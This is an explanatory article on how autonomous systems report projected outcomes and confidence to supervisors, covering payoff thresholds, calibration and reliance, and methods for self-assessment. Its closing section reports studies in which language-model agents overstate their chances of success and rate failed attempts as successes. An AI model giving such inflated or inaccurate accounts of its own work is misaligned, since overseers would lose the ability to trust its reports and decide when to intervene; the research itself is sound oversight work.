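# Communicating projected outcomes and confidence intervals to human supervisors of autonomous systems

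## What the supervisor decides and what the machine can report

An autonomous system is a robot, vehicle or software agent that chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. The supervisor is the person who assigns the task, watches its progress and can stop it or take over. Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe it as the human role in starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, and they apply the term to aircraft, power stations, undersea vehicles and factory robots. They compare the supervisor to a manager who gives staff general directions and receives summaries from them. In the simplest case, an elevator operator sees a late passenger and presses the button that reopens the doors.

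A supervisor who works from summaries cannot follow everything the system does, and might be unable to weigh it all even with full access. Sheridan and Hennessy therefore asked designers for systems that provide only the information a particular decision requires, in the most understandable form, alert the supervisor when something needs attention, and outline the likely results of the alternatives. That outline is in effect the machine's forecast of its own work, and its usefulness depends first on which decision the supervisor has to make.

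### Three moments of decision

Sheridan and Hennessy split the supervisor's work into a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning. In *Automation*, Sheridan counts six because he lists diagnosing problems separately. A report about expected results can affect three choices within the cycle. Before the task starts, the supervisor chooses whether to assign it, and under which plan. While it runs, the supervisor chooses whether to leave the system alone, watch it more closely or take over. When it ends, the supervisor chooses whether to accept the result, check it or order the work again.

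*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause et al., 2020) also divides a robot's self-assessment into reports made before, during and after a task. In its imagined rescue mission, a supervisor first asks whether the robot can get into a partly collapsed building. Once inside, the robot reports that a door will not open and that it probably cannot break it down, so the supervisor tells it to look for a hole in the wall. Afterwards the supervisor asks how it got into the room. For the first report, the robot combines the known success rates of the planned actions. For the second, it compares its progress with the plan and forecasts what remains. For the third, it uses a record of what happened, which also serves to correct the stored success rates.

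*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, a 2022 robot study, warns that in complex or lengthy tasks a robot's initial self-assessment can quickly become outdated, leading the person to unintentionally push the robot beyond its competence.

### The quantities

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts what a system can show into three levels. The first is its current state, goals and proposed actions, and the second is its reasoning. The third is its projections, which include the predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty in both. Chen and colleagues add that a supervisor short of time may need only the first and third levels. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, says an operator should also understand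 a system's tendency to make errors, and Sheridan and Hennessy wanted the system to keep data on its own operating history. Together with the three kinds of projection, these make five quantities, shown here for an imaginary delivery truck.

| Quantity | Example | Decision it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Projected outcome | Arrival at 14:20 with a third of the fuel left | Choosing between plans; noticing a departure from the plan |
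| Success probability | 70% chance of arriving by 15:00 | Sending or declining; continuing or stopping |
| Error likelihood | The detector misses 2% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear stretches | How closely to watch, and for what |
| Interval | Arrival between 14:05 and 15:10, with 90% probability | Leaving a margin, or gathering more information first |
| Reliability history | 46 of the last 50 deliveries arrived on time | How much weight to give the other figures; whether to check the result |

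A 70% chance of success means little until someone has decided whether a late delivery, or a delivery with a dented truck, counts as a success. The interval in the table applies to a single future trip. An interval around an average success rate describes something different and is calculated differently.

Error likelihood deserves its own row because some kinds of error do more harm than others, which a single accuracy figure would hide. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a rule for deciding whether a person or a machine should watch for failures. The rule uses the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each, the prior probability of a failure, the losses from wrong decisions and the benefits of right ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault occurs in one hour out of a hundred. The machine misses 2% of faults and gives a false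 alarm in 5% of the hours without a fault, while the person misses 20% and gives false alarms in 1%. Suppose also that a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 100, and ignore the benefits. The machine's expected loss per hour is 0.01 × 0.02 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1, or about 0.07, and the person's is about 0.21. The machine is the better watcher, although it is wrong in about 5% of all hours and the person in only about 1%. If a miss counts as a loss of only 10, the person is the better watcher, with an expected loss of about 0.03 against the machine's 0.05.

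### The threshold for sending

When the payoffs are simple, it is easy to derive how high a success probability must be before the supervisor should let the system go ahead. In *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, McGinley and Ahmed describe an experiment in which people decided whether to dispatch a simulated truck that a roaming bandit might intercept. A successful delivery earned 1 point, a failed one lost 1 point, and declining to send the truck lost 0.25 points.

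Let p be the chance of success. Sending then pays, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

Declining scores −0.25 whatever p is. Sending scores 2p − 1 on average, so it is the better choice when p exceeds 0.375. A truck with a 40% chance of success should go, even though it will probably fail, because a hundred such trips lose 20 points on average, while a hundred refusals lose 25.

Now let a failure cost 10 points. Sending pays p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10, and the threshold climbs to 9.75/11, about 0.886. A truck with an 80% chance of success was an obvious "go" under the first payoffs, where sending it was worth 0.6 points. Under the second it loses 1.2 points on average and should stay in the depot. In general, if success earns S, failure costs F and declining costs D, the supervisor should send when

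p > (F − D) / (S + F).

Only p in this formula comes from the machine. The other terms describe what is at stake, and they can change from one day to the next while the machine stays the same. A system that reports only "go" or "no go" therefore has somebody's estimate of the stakes built into it, and the supervisor may not know whose. The formula also shows how precise a report has to be. If the threshold is 0.375, the decision is the same whether the truck's chance is 0.6 or 0.9, but if the threshold is 0.886, the difference between 0.85 and 0.92 changes the decision.

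The same arithmetic applies to the later decisions, with different costs. Halfway along the route, the cost of calling the truck back replaces the cost of declining. If that is 0.5, the supervisor should let the truck continue whenever its remaining chance of success exceeds 0.25. At the end, the supervisor decides whether to check the work. Suppose a full check costs 0.5 and finds every fault, and a fault that slips through costs 10 more than one caught in time. If p is the chance that the work is sound, accepting it unchecked makes sense only when 10(1 − p) is below 0.5, so p must exceed 95%.

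All this assumes that average results over many decisions are what matter. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria, and a supervisor with a single irreplaceable rover could reasonably set a stricter threshold than the formula gives.

### Chance in the world and ignorance about it

A success probability can be below 100% for two reasons. Some things are still undecided when the truck leaves, such as which way the bandit will turn. Others are already settled but unknown, such as whether a bridge on the route is still standing. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic.

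The distinction between chance and ignorance doesn't affect a simple choice between sending a truck and declining. Suppose one truck has a 60% chance of success because of the bandit, and another has a 60% chance because the bridge is standing with probability 0.6 and nothing else can go wrong. Under the original payoffs, sending either is worth 0.2 points. The distinction matters when the supervisor can investigate before deciding. If a drone can check the bridge, the supervisor can send the second truck only if the bridge is up, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.25), or 0.5 points. The check is therefore worth up to 0.3 points. Checking beforehand wouldn't help the first truck in the same way, because the risk from the bandit is a matter of chance that can't be resolved in advance.

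If a report merges the two sources of uncertainty into one number, the supervisor can't tell whether it is worth waiting for more information. Some reports leave out the second source entirely. The framework that McGinley and Ahmed use breaks a machine's self-confidence into five factors. One of them, outcome assessment, measures whether the range of possible results under the chosen plan looks good enough. The other four cover whether the machine interpreted the command correctly, whether its model of the world is valid, how good the approximations in its planning software are, and how well it did on similar problems in the past. The formula for outcome assessment assumes full confidence in these four. A high score therefore means that the plan does well in the modelled world, and an error in the machine's map would not change the score.

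### Calibration and discrimination

The threshold rule works only if the stated p is reliable, which depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is how well the reports separate the tasks that will succeed from those that will fail.

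In a hypothetical set of ten missions, five succeed. System A assigns a 0.8 probability of success to five of the missions, and four of those succeed. It assigns 0.2 to the other five, and one of those succeeds. A is perfectly calibrated on this record. It also discriminates between successes and failures, but imperfectly, since one mission rated 0.8 failed and one rated 0.2 succeeded.

The Brier score measures the overall quality of such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result over all missions, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. A perfect score is 0. In A's upper group, each of the four successes contributes (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the failure contributes 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 0.80. The lower group is the mirror image and also totals 0.80, so A's Brier score is 1.60 / 10 = 0.16.

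System B states the average success rate, 0.5, for every mission, so it is perfectly calibrated too. But because its report never changes, it doesn't help a supervisor decide which trucks to hold back. Each mission contributes 0.25, so B's Brier score is 0.25.

System C sorts the missions into the same two groups as A, but its figures are too high. It reports 0.95 where A reports 0.8, and 0.60 where A reports 0.2.

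Two further measures help distinguish these cases. To calculate expected calibration error, an analyst groups forecasts with similar values, finds the gap between the average stated probability and the actual success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result depends somewhat on how the analyst draws the groups. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen successful mission had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means the forecasts separate successes from failures perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance.

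The last two columns of the table show how many points a supervisor earns over the ten missions if they take each report at face value and apply the threshold.

| System | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score | Points if failure costs 1 | Points if failure costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 | +1.75 | −2.50 |
| B | 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | −2.50 |
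| C | 0.95 and 0.60 | 0.275 | 0.80 | 0.251 | 0 | −7.25 |

B and C have almost the same Brier score for opposite reasons. The score is a base that depends only on how mixed the results are (here 0.25), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. A and C both have a credit of 0.09, but C also has a penalty of about 0.091, which cancels it. C's fault is easy to repair. Anyone with C's record can read 0.95 as 0.8 and 0.60 as 0.2, which makes its forecasts match A's. Relabelling can't help B, because B gives every mission the same label.

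When the penalty for failure is 1, A's supervisor sends five trucks and holds back five, while the supervisors of B and C send all of theirs. B does worse than A because it lacks discrimination, so its reports give no reason to hold back one truck rather than another. C separates the missions as well as A does but does worse because it is poorly calibrated. It reports 0.60 for the weaker five missions, which is above the threshold of 0.375, although only one of the five succeeds. When the penalty is 10, A's discrimination doesn't help, because even its best missions fall short of the new threshold of 0.886 and its supervisor holds back every truck. C's exaggeration does more damage than it did at the lower penalty. Its report of 0.95 for the stronger five missions clears the threshold, so five trucks leave, and the one failure among them wipes out the gains from the other four.

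Ten missions are far too few to establish calibration. A truck with a 50% chance of success on each trip will succeed on at least four of five trips about 19% of the time.

### Appropriate reliance

A supervisor relies on the system appropriately by letting it act when that gives the better expected result and stepping in when it does not. Overreliance means letting it act when stepping in would be better on average, and underreliance is the reverse. The review *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined much of the controllers' potential benefit.

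Many experiments use a simpler definition, based on hindsight. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and found the terms and measures still fragmented. In the common usage they report, a person over-relies by accepting wrong advice and under-relies by rejecting right advice. This is easy to score, but the score depends on something nobody could know at the time. The supervisor who sends trucks when the chance is 40% under the original payoffs chooses correctly every time, but would be scored as over-relying in six cases out of ten.

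Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show that the hindsight definition leads to a contradiction. When a person with an AI adviser does worse than the AI alone, the natural diagnosis is that the person relied on it too little. Researchers who applied the hindsight definition to such results called the problem overreliance, because they found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff. They ask how often the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in cases where the person and the AI disagree. A person who follows the AI more often than that is overrelying on it, and one who follows it less often is underrelying.

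They then split the lost payoff into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it about as often as one should but on the wrong occasions. In the ten missions, with A's reports available and a failure losing 1 point, the best policy sends the five trucks rated 0.8 and earns 1.75 points. A supervisor who sends all ten earns 0, and the whole shortfall is reliance loss. Another supervisor sends the right number, five, but picks them at random and earns −1.25 on average. This shortfall is larger, and all of it is discrimination loss. Advice to trust the machine more or less would not help this second supervisor, who needs to look at the reports.

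Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, partly because the question is easy to ask. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill affect whether trust leads to reliance. They also extend the idea of calibration from forecasts to trust, which is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Chen and colleagues conclude that trust should fall when a clearer display reveals that a system is unreliable; a display that raises trust in such a system makes matters worse.

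The evidence gives little reason to use trust ratings to judge whether supervisors decide well. McGinley and Ahmed say that self-confidence reports in the truck experiment had a strong positive effect on the delivery score and a weaker one on stated trust. Bhaskara compared five studies of more and less informative displays and found inconsistent results for trust. In one, trust rose only when the display included uncertainty; in another, information about the system's reasoning raised trust, but adding uncertainty did not.

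Heavier use of a system also does not show that people have good reason to rely on it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The participants were taking advice rather than supervising a running system, but they similarly had to judge a machine by its record. When they saw the correct answer after each round, a model that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%.

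## How a planning system forecasts its own outcome

To apply the threshold rule, a supervisor needs a value for p before the truck leaves the depot. If the route is new, past trips can't be used to estimate it. But a system that plans with a model of its surroundings can forecast the outcome by using that model to simulate the chosen plan many times and recording how each run ends. The five-factor framework from the truck experiment, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, works this way. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculations.

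### The task as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical description of a task in which actions have uncertain results. It lists the states the system can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each action in each state. The word "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the system reached that state.

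Israelsen and colleagues use the example of a truck delivering doughnuts on a road network where a motorcycle gang may intercept it. A state consists of the positions of the truck and the gang. At each step the truck can go straight, turn left or right, go back or stay put. The truck loses 100 points for each step on the road and 1,000 if it is captured, and gains 1,000 if it arrives safely.

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The planning software, or solver, looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually discounting later rewards. One method, value iteration, can find the best policy, but it has to work through every combination of state and action. Larger problems need approximations such as Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the current state and improves with more computing time.

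The solver's expected reward is of little use to a supervisor as a forecast. It is an average, so it doesn't show how bad the worst results are or how often they occur. Its scale is also arbitrary, since multiplying every reward by ten makes the expected reward ten times larger without changing the best policy. Designers often adjust the rewards until the system behaves as they want, and the resulting numbers needn't match how bad a late or lost delivery is for the supervisor. Israelsen and colleagues therefore judge the simulated results against a separate standard that the user sets.

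### From simulated runs to a score

Each simulated run starts with the truck and the gang in their known positions. The program follows the policy, samples each next state from the model's probabilities, and adds up the undiscounted rewards. A run in which the truck spends six steps on the road and then arrives safely totals 1,000 − 600 = 400 points. After thousands of runs, the totals approximate the full distribution of results under that policy.

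The user's standard is a minimum acceptable result, written z*. In the doughnut example z* is 0, which means that the truck must arrive uncaptured within ten steps. The program compares each run's total, z, with this minimum and calculates two averages:

G = the average of (z − z*) over all runs, with runs below z* counted as 0

L = the average of (z* − z) over all runs, with runs above z* counted as 0

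G is the average gain above the minimum, and L is the average shortfall below it. The ratio G/L can be anything from zero to infinity, so the framework converts it to a score between −1 and 1, called the outcome assessment:

score = (G − L) / (G + L).

Suppose a plan has equal chances of ending at +25 and at −5, and the minimum, z*, is 0. Then G is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and L is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so the ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or 2/3. The odds of success are 1, because the plan is as likely to miss the minimum as to exceed it. The ratio is higher than the odds because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

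G − L is the average result minus z*, so the score is positive whenever the plan does better than the minimum on average. To see how this relates to the threshold rule, take the truck with a 40% chance of success, where success earns 1 point and failure loses 1. If z* is −0.25, the payoff for declining, G is 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.50 and L is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The score is 0.05, and the truck should go. If z* is 0, the same truck scores −0.2, although sending it is still the better choice. A supervisor who wants to read a positive score as "go" must therefore set the minimum at the value of the alternative.

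Even an optimal plan can get a low score. Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 deliveries under an optimal policy on one road network. The total rewards fell into two clusters, one for arrivals and one for captures, and captures were slightly more common. The score was below zero even though no other policy had a higher expected reward in the model. In a separate set of three networks, the score was −1 where the truck had no way past the gang, and it rose with the number of escape routes.

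### Five verbal labels

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, the program ran 100 simulations for each navigation task, with the minimum fixed at 0, and turned the score into one of five confidence labels. The supervisor then read a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

The first two columns below give that study's scale. The other two follow from the formula, and the last applies only when success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 and the minimum is 0.

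| Label | Score | Ratio of average gain to average shortfall | Chance of success with equal stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | −1 to −0.75 | below 0.14 | below 12.5% |
| Bad | −0.75 to −0.25 | 0.14 to 0.6 | 12.5% to 37.5% |
| Fair | −0.25 to 0.25 | 0.6 to 1.67 | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| Good | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1.67 to 7 | 62.5% to 87.5% |
| Very good | 0.75 to 1 | above 7 | above 87.5% |

The labels correspond to different probabilities when the stakes are unequal. If failure deducts 10 points and the minimum stays at 0, "fair" covers chances of success from about 86% to 94%. The threshold for sending the truck, 88.6%, is within that range, so a supervisor who sees only "fair" can't tell whether to send it.

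Participants in the study were told that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of their expectations. That is accurate only when gains and losses are about the same size. The plan with equal chances of +25 and −5 also fits that description, but its score of 2/3 puts it in the "good" category.

### Different plans with the same score

A plan that usually gains a little but occasionally loses a lot can get the same score as one that usually loses a little but occasionally gains a lot. Suppose one plan gains 10 points 95% of the time and loses 38 points 5% of the time, while a second gains 190 points 5% of the time and loses 2 points 95% of the time. With z* at 0, both have an average gain of 9.5 and an average shortfall of 1.9, so both have a ratio of 5, a score of 2/3 and the label "good". Their average result is also the same, at 7.6 points. A supervisor who must avoid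 losing 38 points even once would still need to know which plan the system will use.

The score is equally insensitive at the top of its range. A plan that always beats the minimum scores 1, whether by one point or a thousand.

Israelsen and colleagues suggest several ways to separate such cases. One is to square the gains and shortfalls before averaging them, which gives large ones more weight. In the example, this lowers the first plan's score to 0.14 and raises the second's to almost 1. Squaring gives more weight to the rare loss of 38, but also to the rare gain of 190, and the resulting figures are harder to explain to someone without technical training.

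Another way is to recalculate the score for a range of minimums (z*). With z* at −10, the second plan scores 1 because it never loses more than 2 points, while the first scores 0.86. The simplest addition is the probability of success, which the simulation already contains. It is 95% for the first plan and 5% for the second.

### Several kinds of outcome

A single total can also combine results that a supervisor would want to see separately. In the doughnut task, a truck that spends a long time dodging the gang loses points at every step. The total therefore mainly reflects how quickly the truck reaches its destination and is a poor measure of how well it avoids capture.

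Generalized outcome assessment, a discrete version of the formula, replaces points with ranked classes of outcome. The user sorts all possible outcomes into classes, from worst to best, and chooses the lowest acceptable class. Each acceptable outcome counts as 1 plus the number of classes it is above that minimum. Each unacceptable outcome counts as the number of classes it is below it. The extra 1 makes an outcome exactly at the minimum count as a success rather than as zero.

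Suppose a delivery can end in four ways: the truck is lost (class 1, 5% chance), it returns undelivered (class 2, 15%), it arrives late (class 3, 30%) or it arrives on time (class 4, 50%). If a late arrival is acceptable, the gain is 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 2 = 1.30 and the shortfall is 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25. The ratio is 5.2 and the score is 0.68, or "good". If only an on-time arrival is acceptable, the gain drops to 0.50 and the shortfall rises to 0.75, so the score is −0.2, or "fair".

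The ranks let users combine outcomes that have no common unit, but they treat every step between classes as equal. In this example, losing the truck counts as only one step worse than bringing it back without making the delivery. If the real difference is much greater, the user can calculate a separate score for the risk of loss. Israelsen and colleagues allow several scores to be reported side by side.

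### Solver quality

A poor forecast can result from a hard task or from poor planning, and the outcome assessment doesn't distinguish between them. Israelsen and colleagues ran their easiest road network with two policies, one from a solver that had finished its calculations and one from a solver that had stopped too early. Every delivery under the unfinished policy ended below zero, so its score was −1. The forecast was correct for that policy, but a supervisor could easily have concluded that the route was impassable, when the truck only needed more computing time.

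The solver quality factor addresses this problem by comparing the system's policy with a trusted solver, a slower program that uses more computing power than the system can carry. The best possible policy would be the ideal benchmark, but a system that had it wouldn't need an approximation. Engineers run the trusted solver in advance on practice tasks and train a statistical model to predict, from the features of a new task, the mean and spread of the rewards the trusted solver would obtain. For the doughnut problem, they used 341 randomly generated road networks.

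When a new task comes up, the system simulates its own policy and compares the resulting distribution of rewards with the one predicted for a trusted solver. The result depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which has the higher average, and how large the gap is relative to the range of rewards in the practice tasks. Including the range prevents trivial differences from looking serious. Two solvers that reliably earn 1 and 2 points have distributions that barely overlap, but the difference is negligible if rewards range from −1,000 to 1,000. The result is a number between 0 and 2, where 1 means that the system's solver is as good as the trusted one.

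Two further tests compared solvers directly, without the trained model, and varied how many steps ahead each one looked. On a 13-intersection network, solvers that looked six to ten steps ahead all scored close to 1. On a 45-intersection network, where the trusted solver looked 25 steps ahead, one that looked ten steps ahead scored only 0.43. So a solver that works well on one map may be inadequate on a larger one.

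Looking further ahead didn't always help. On the larger network, a solver that looked only one step ahead scored 0.83, better than those that looked 4 to 19 steps ahead. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that moderate foresight made the truck linger on the road to avoid capture, which lost it points.

The method describes each distribution only by its mean and spread, which can't show the two clusters that delivery results tend to form. The standard also depends on the quality of the trusted solver, so a score above 1 can mean that the trusted solver did badly.

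### The factors that remain hard to compute

*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) reported that researchers had studied only outcome assessment and solver quality. The 2024 paper discusses possible approaches to model quality, alignment quality and past experience but provides no finished method for any of them.

Model quality is the easiest of the three to assess. If the system logs its trips, statistical tests can show how likely the logged events were under its model. Such tests exist for models with explicit transition probabilities, but they are harder to design when the probabilities are implicit in a simulator or a neural network. They also need data, so a truck entering a new road network can't test its model of that network before its first delivery there.

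Alignment quality is how well the formal task matches what the user wants. One part is whether the rewards rank results as the user would, which researchers have techniques for checking. The other part is whether the states and actions cover everything the user cares about, and Israelsen and colleagues knew of no technique for measuring that. For example, if a model doesn't represent road damage, its forecast can't show that a route will damage the road.

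Past experience covers what the system, or others like it, learned on real jobs. Israelsen and colleagues imagine that high fuel prices lead the gang to stop chasing trucks and ambush them in places that are hard to escape. The truck's model contains nothing about ambushes, but another delivery company might already know about them. It is hard to decide which earlier jobs are similar enough to count and how far they should change the forecast.

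### Why a precise forecast can be false

The ambush example shows how a wrong model can produce a forecast that looks exact. Suppose, with invented figures, that deliveries succeed 90% of the time in the truck's model but only 60% of the time on the road. Ten thousand simulated runs will give an estimate close to 90%, with a typical sampling error of 0.3 percentage points. A million runs will reduce that error to 0.03 points, but the estimate will still be about 30 points too high, because extra runs don't correct the model.

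If a failed trip loses 10 points, a forecast 90% chance of success exceeds the 88.6% threshold for sending the truck, so the supervisor sends it. The expected loss is 0.1 points per trip, compared with 0.25 for declining, but the actual average loss is 3.4 points.

A high solver quality score would not protect against this, because both solvers plan for the same modelled roads. Israelsen and colleagues discuss using the Brier score to check forecasts against real or simulated results. Only real results would reveal the ambushes, since the model's simulations contain none. The framework also cannot warn about a danger that nobody designed it to detect, as its developers acknowledge.

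### Checking the assumptions instead

A different approach is to monitor whether the planner's assumptions hold. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, ask designers to list the assumptions behind each part of the robot's software, such as a clear camera image, stationary obstacles or wheels that drive straight. The designers write a small program to check each assumption. Other programs measure progress, such as average speed or the share of the distance covered.

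At any moment, the results of these checks form a profile of the robot's situation. The method searches a record of practice runs for moments with a similar profile. For each match, it takes the time the robot actually needed from that point and divides it by the time the planner had predicted. It then applies these correction factors to the current plan:

predicted total time = time elapsed + planner's remaining time × correction factor.

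Suppose a robot has been driving for 60 seconds, the planner predicts another 100, and the time limit is 220. Five equally similar moments from practice have correction factors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.4. Multiplying the remaining 100 seconds by each factor and adding the first 60 gives predicted totals of 170, 190, 210, 240 and 300 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the success probability is 60%. The actual method gives closer matches more weight.

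Unlike a simulation of the plan, this method can correct for a wrong model. In one test, a simulated robot planned its route for one maze while moving through another that differed in features such as the walls, the rewards or the reliability of the robot's movements. Its planner used value iteration, so the plan could be optimal for the planner's model but not for the actual maze. Cao and colleagues built the record from runs in which the planner's description of the maze was right or had one error, then tested the method on runs with two errors. By halfway through the allotted time, its forecasts separated successes from failures well. The same was true for a simulated robot driving to its charger and a real robot arm arranging nine blocks on a table. These results don't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual success rates.

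The method depends on practice runs that included similar problems. In one run, Cao and colleagues damaged the driving robot's wheels so severely that it went in circles. The checks detected the violated assumptions at once, but the predicted chance of success stayed high for a long time because no practice run had included such severe damage. In another run, a person moved each block just as the robot arm reached for it. The check for a changing scene did not work properly, and a forecast that used only the assumption checks continued to predict success. Forecasts that also used the progress measures dropped within 30 to 40 seconds, because those measures showed that the arm was not getting closer to finishing its task.

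It also takes a lot of work to build. For the driving robot, the self-assessment took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the driving software. Cao and colleagues found that checking only the sensor assumptions kept much of the discrimination with less work. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system can rest on a very large number of assumptions and that designers can't know beforehand which will matter. Cao and colleagues make a similar objection to the five-factor framework, saying they see no systematic way to identify and combine all the relevant factors.

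A system could use both methods, and Cao and colleagues propose using self-confidence scores as additional progress measures. A simulated forecast needs no record of failures, so it is available on the first day. Assumption checks can later show that the real world has diverged from the simulation. Both methods need a planner that can predict how a task will unfold. Israelsen and colleagues note that such predictions are much harder to obtain from systems that learn which actions to take without learning a model of the world.

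## How well language-model agents predict their own success

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as a web search, shell command or file edit, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. Unlike the delivery truck's planner, it has no explicit model in which to simulate its plan, so supervisors need another way to get a success probability. Most research on this uses programming tasks, because automated tests can check whether the work succeeded.

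### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get an agent's estimate of its own success is to add a line to the prompt asking for the chance of success as a number from 0 to 100. This adds only a few words of output and works with any model at any stage, but the estimates tend to be too high. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three prompting methods and found that stated confidence exceeded the observed success rate under all of them. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have already committed to rather than criticise them. Higher estimates can still indicate a greater chance of success. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), four models rated their own finished work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Their AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 0.83, well above the 0.5 expected by chance,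 while their calibration error ranged from 0.11 to 0.50.

Another confidence score comes from the probability a language model calculates for each token, or short piece of text, that it writes. An operator with access to these probabilities can average them with almost no extra computation. However, the score reflects how predictable the wording was, and an agent can write an ordinary command in the wrong folder. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested three small open-weight models on tasks of at most ten turns. Even after recalibration, token probabilities gave AUROCs of only 0.45 to 0.70. In one case the calibration error was 0.002 and the AUROC 0.52, so the score conveyed little more than the model's average success rate, much like System B's constant forecast of 0.5.

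A small classifier that read the model's internal activations did better, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. It needs access to those activations and to past runs with known results. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) avoids the need for internal access by training a smaller model to imitate the agent and score its output. On SWE-bench Verified, this method had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.57 for stated confidence. But when the researchers used the score to veto actions, the agent completed 44% of its tasks instead of 49%.

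The operator can also run the task several times. If a checker can grade the attempts, the share that pass is a direct estimate of the success probability. Without a checker, the operator can only see whether the attempts agree. Agreement is hard to define when many different sequences of actions lead to a correct result, and attempts that all make the same mistake also agree. Each attempt takes as much work as the task itself and needs a fresh copy of the environment, so the method can't be used for tasks like sending a payment or an email.

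Running an agent on the same task several times shows how much of the uncertainty about its success is due to chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero wherever users could change it. Agents that solved a task on one run often failed it on another.

Finally, a second instance of the model can review the finished work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested this by having models pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, at command-line tasks. On one set of 100 tasks, a random pick passed 42% of the time, and a perfect reviewer's pick would have passed 85%. Picks by the larger model GLM-5.2 passed 65% of the time, and Qwen3.5-9B's picks from its own attempts passed 54%. On a task from another set, where only one attempt had succeeded,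 Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of the 32 as successes.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of the chance of success at every stage of the same tasks. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose problems require changing 107 lines across four files on average. Three models current at the start of 2026 each attempted all 100. A separate instance of the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but not run it, so it couldn't test the answer.

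Before the work began, the estimating instance received the task description and the existing code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run, it received the agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it received the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). In a variant of this last review, it was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
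| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

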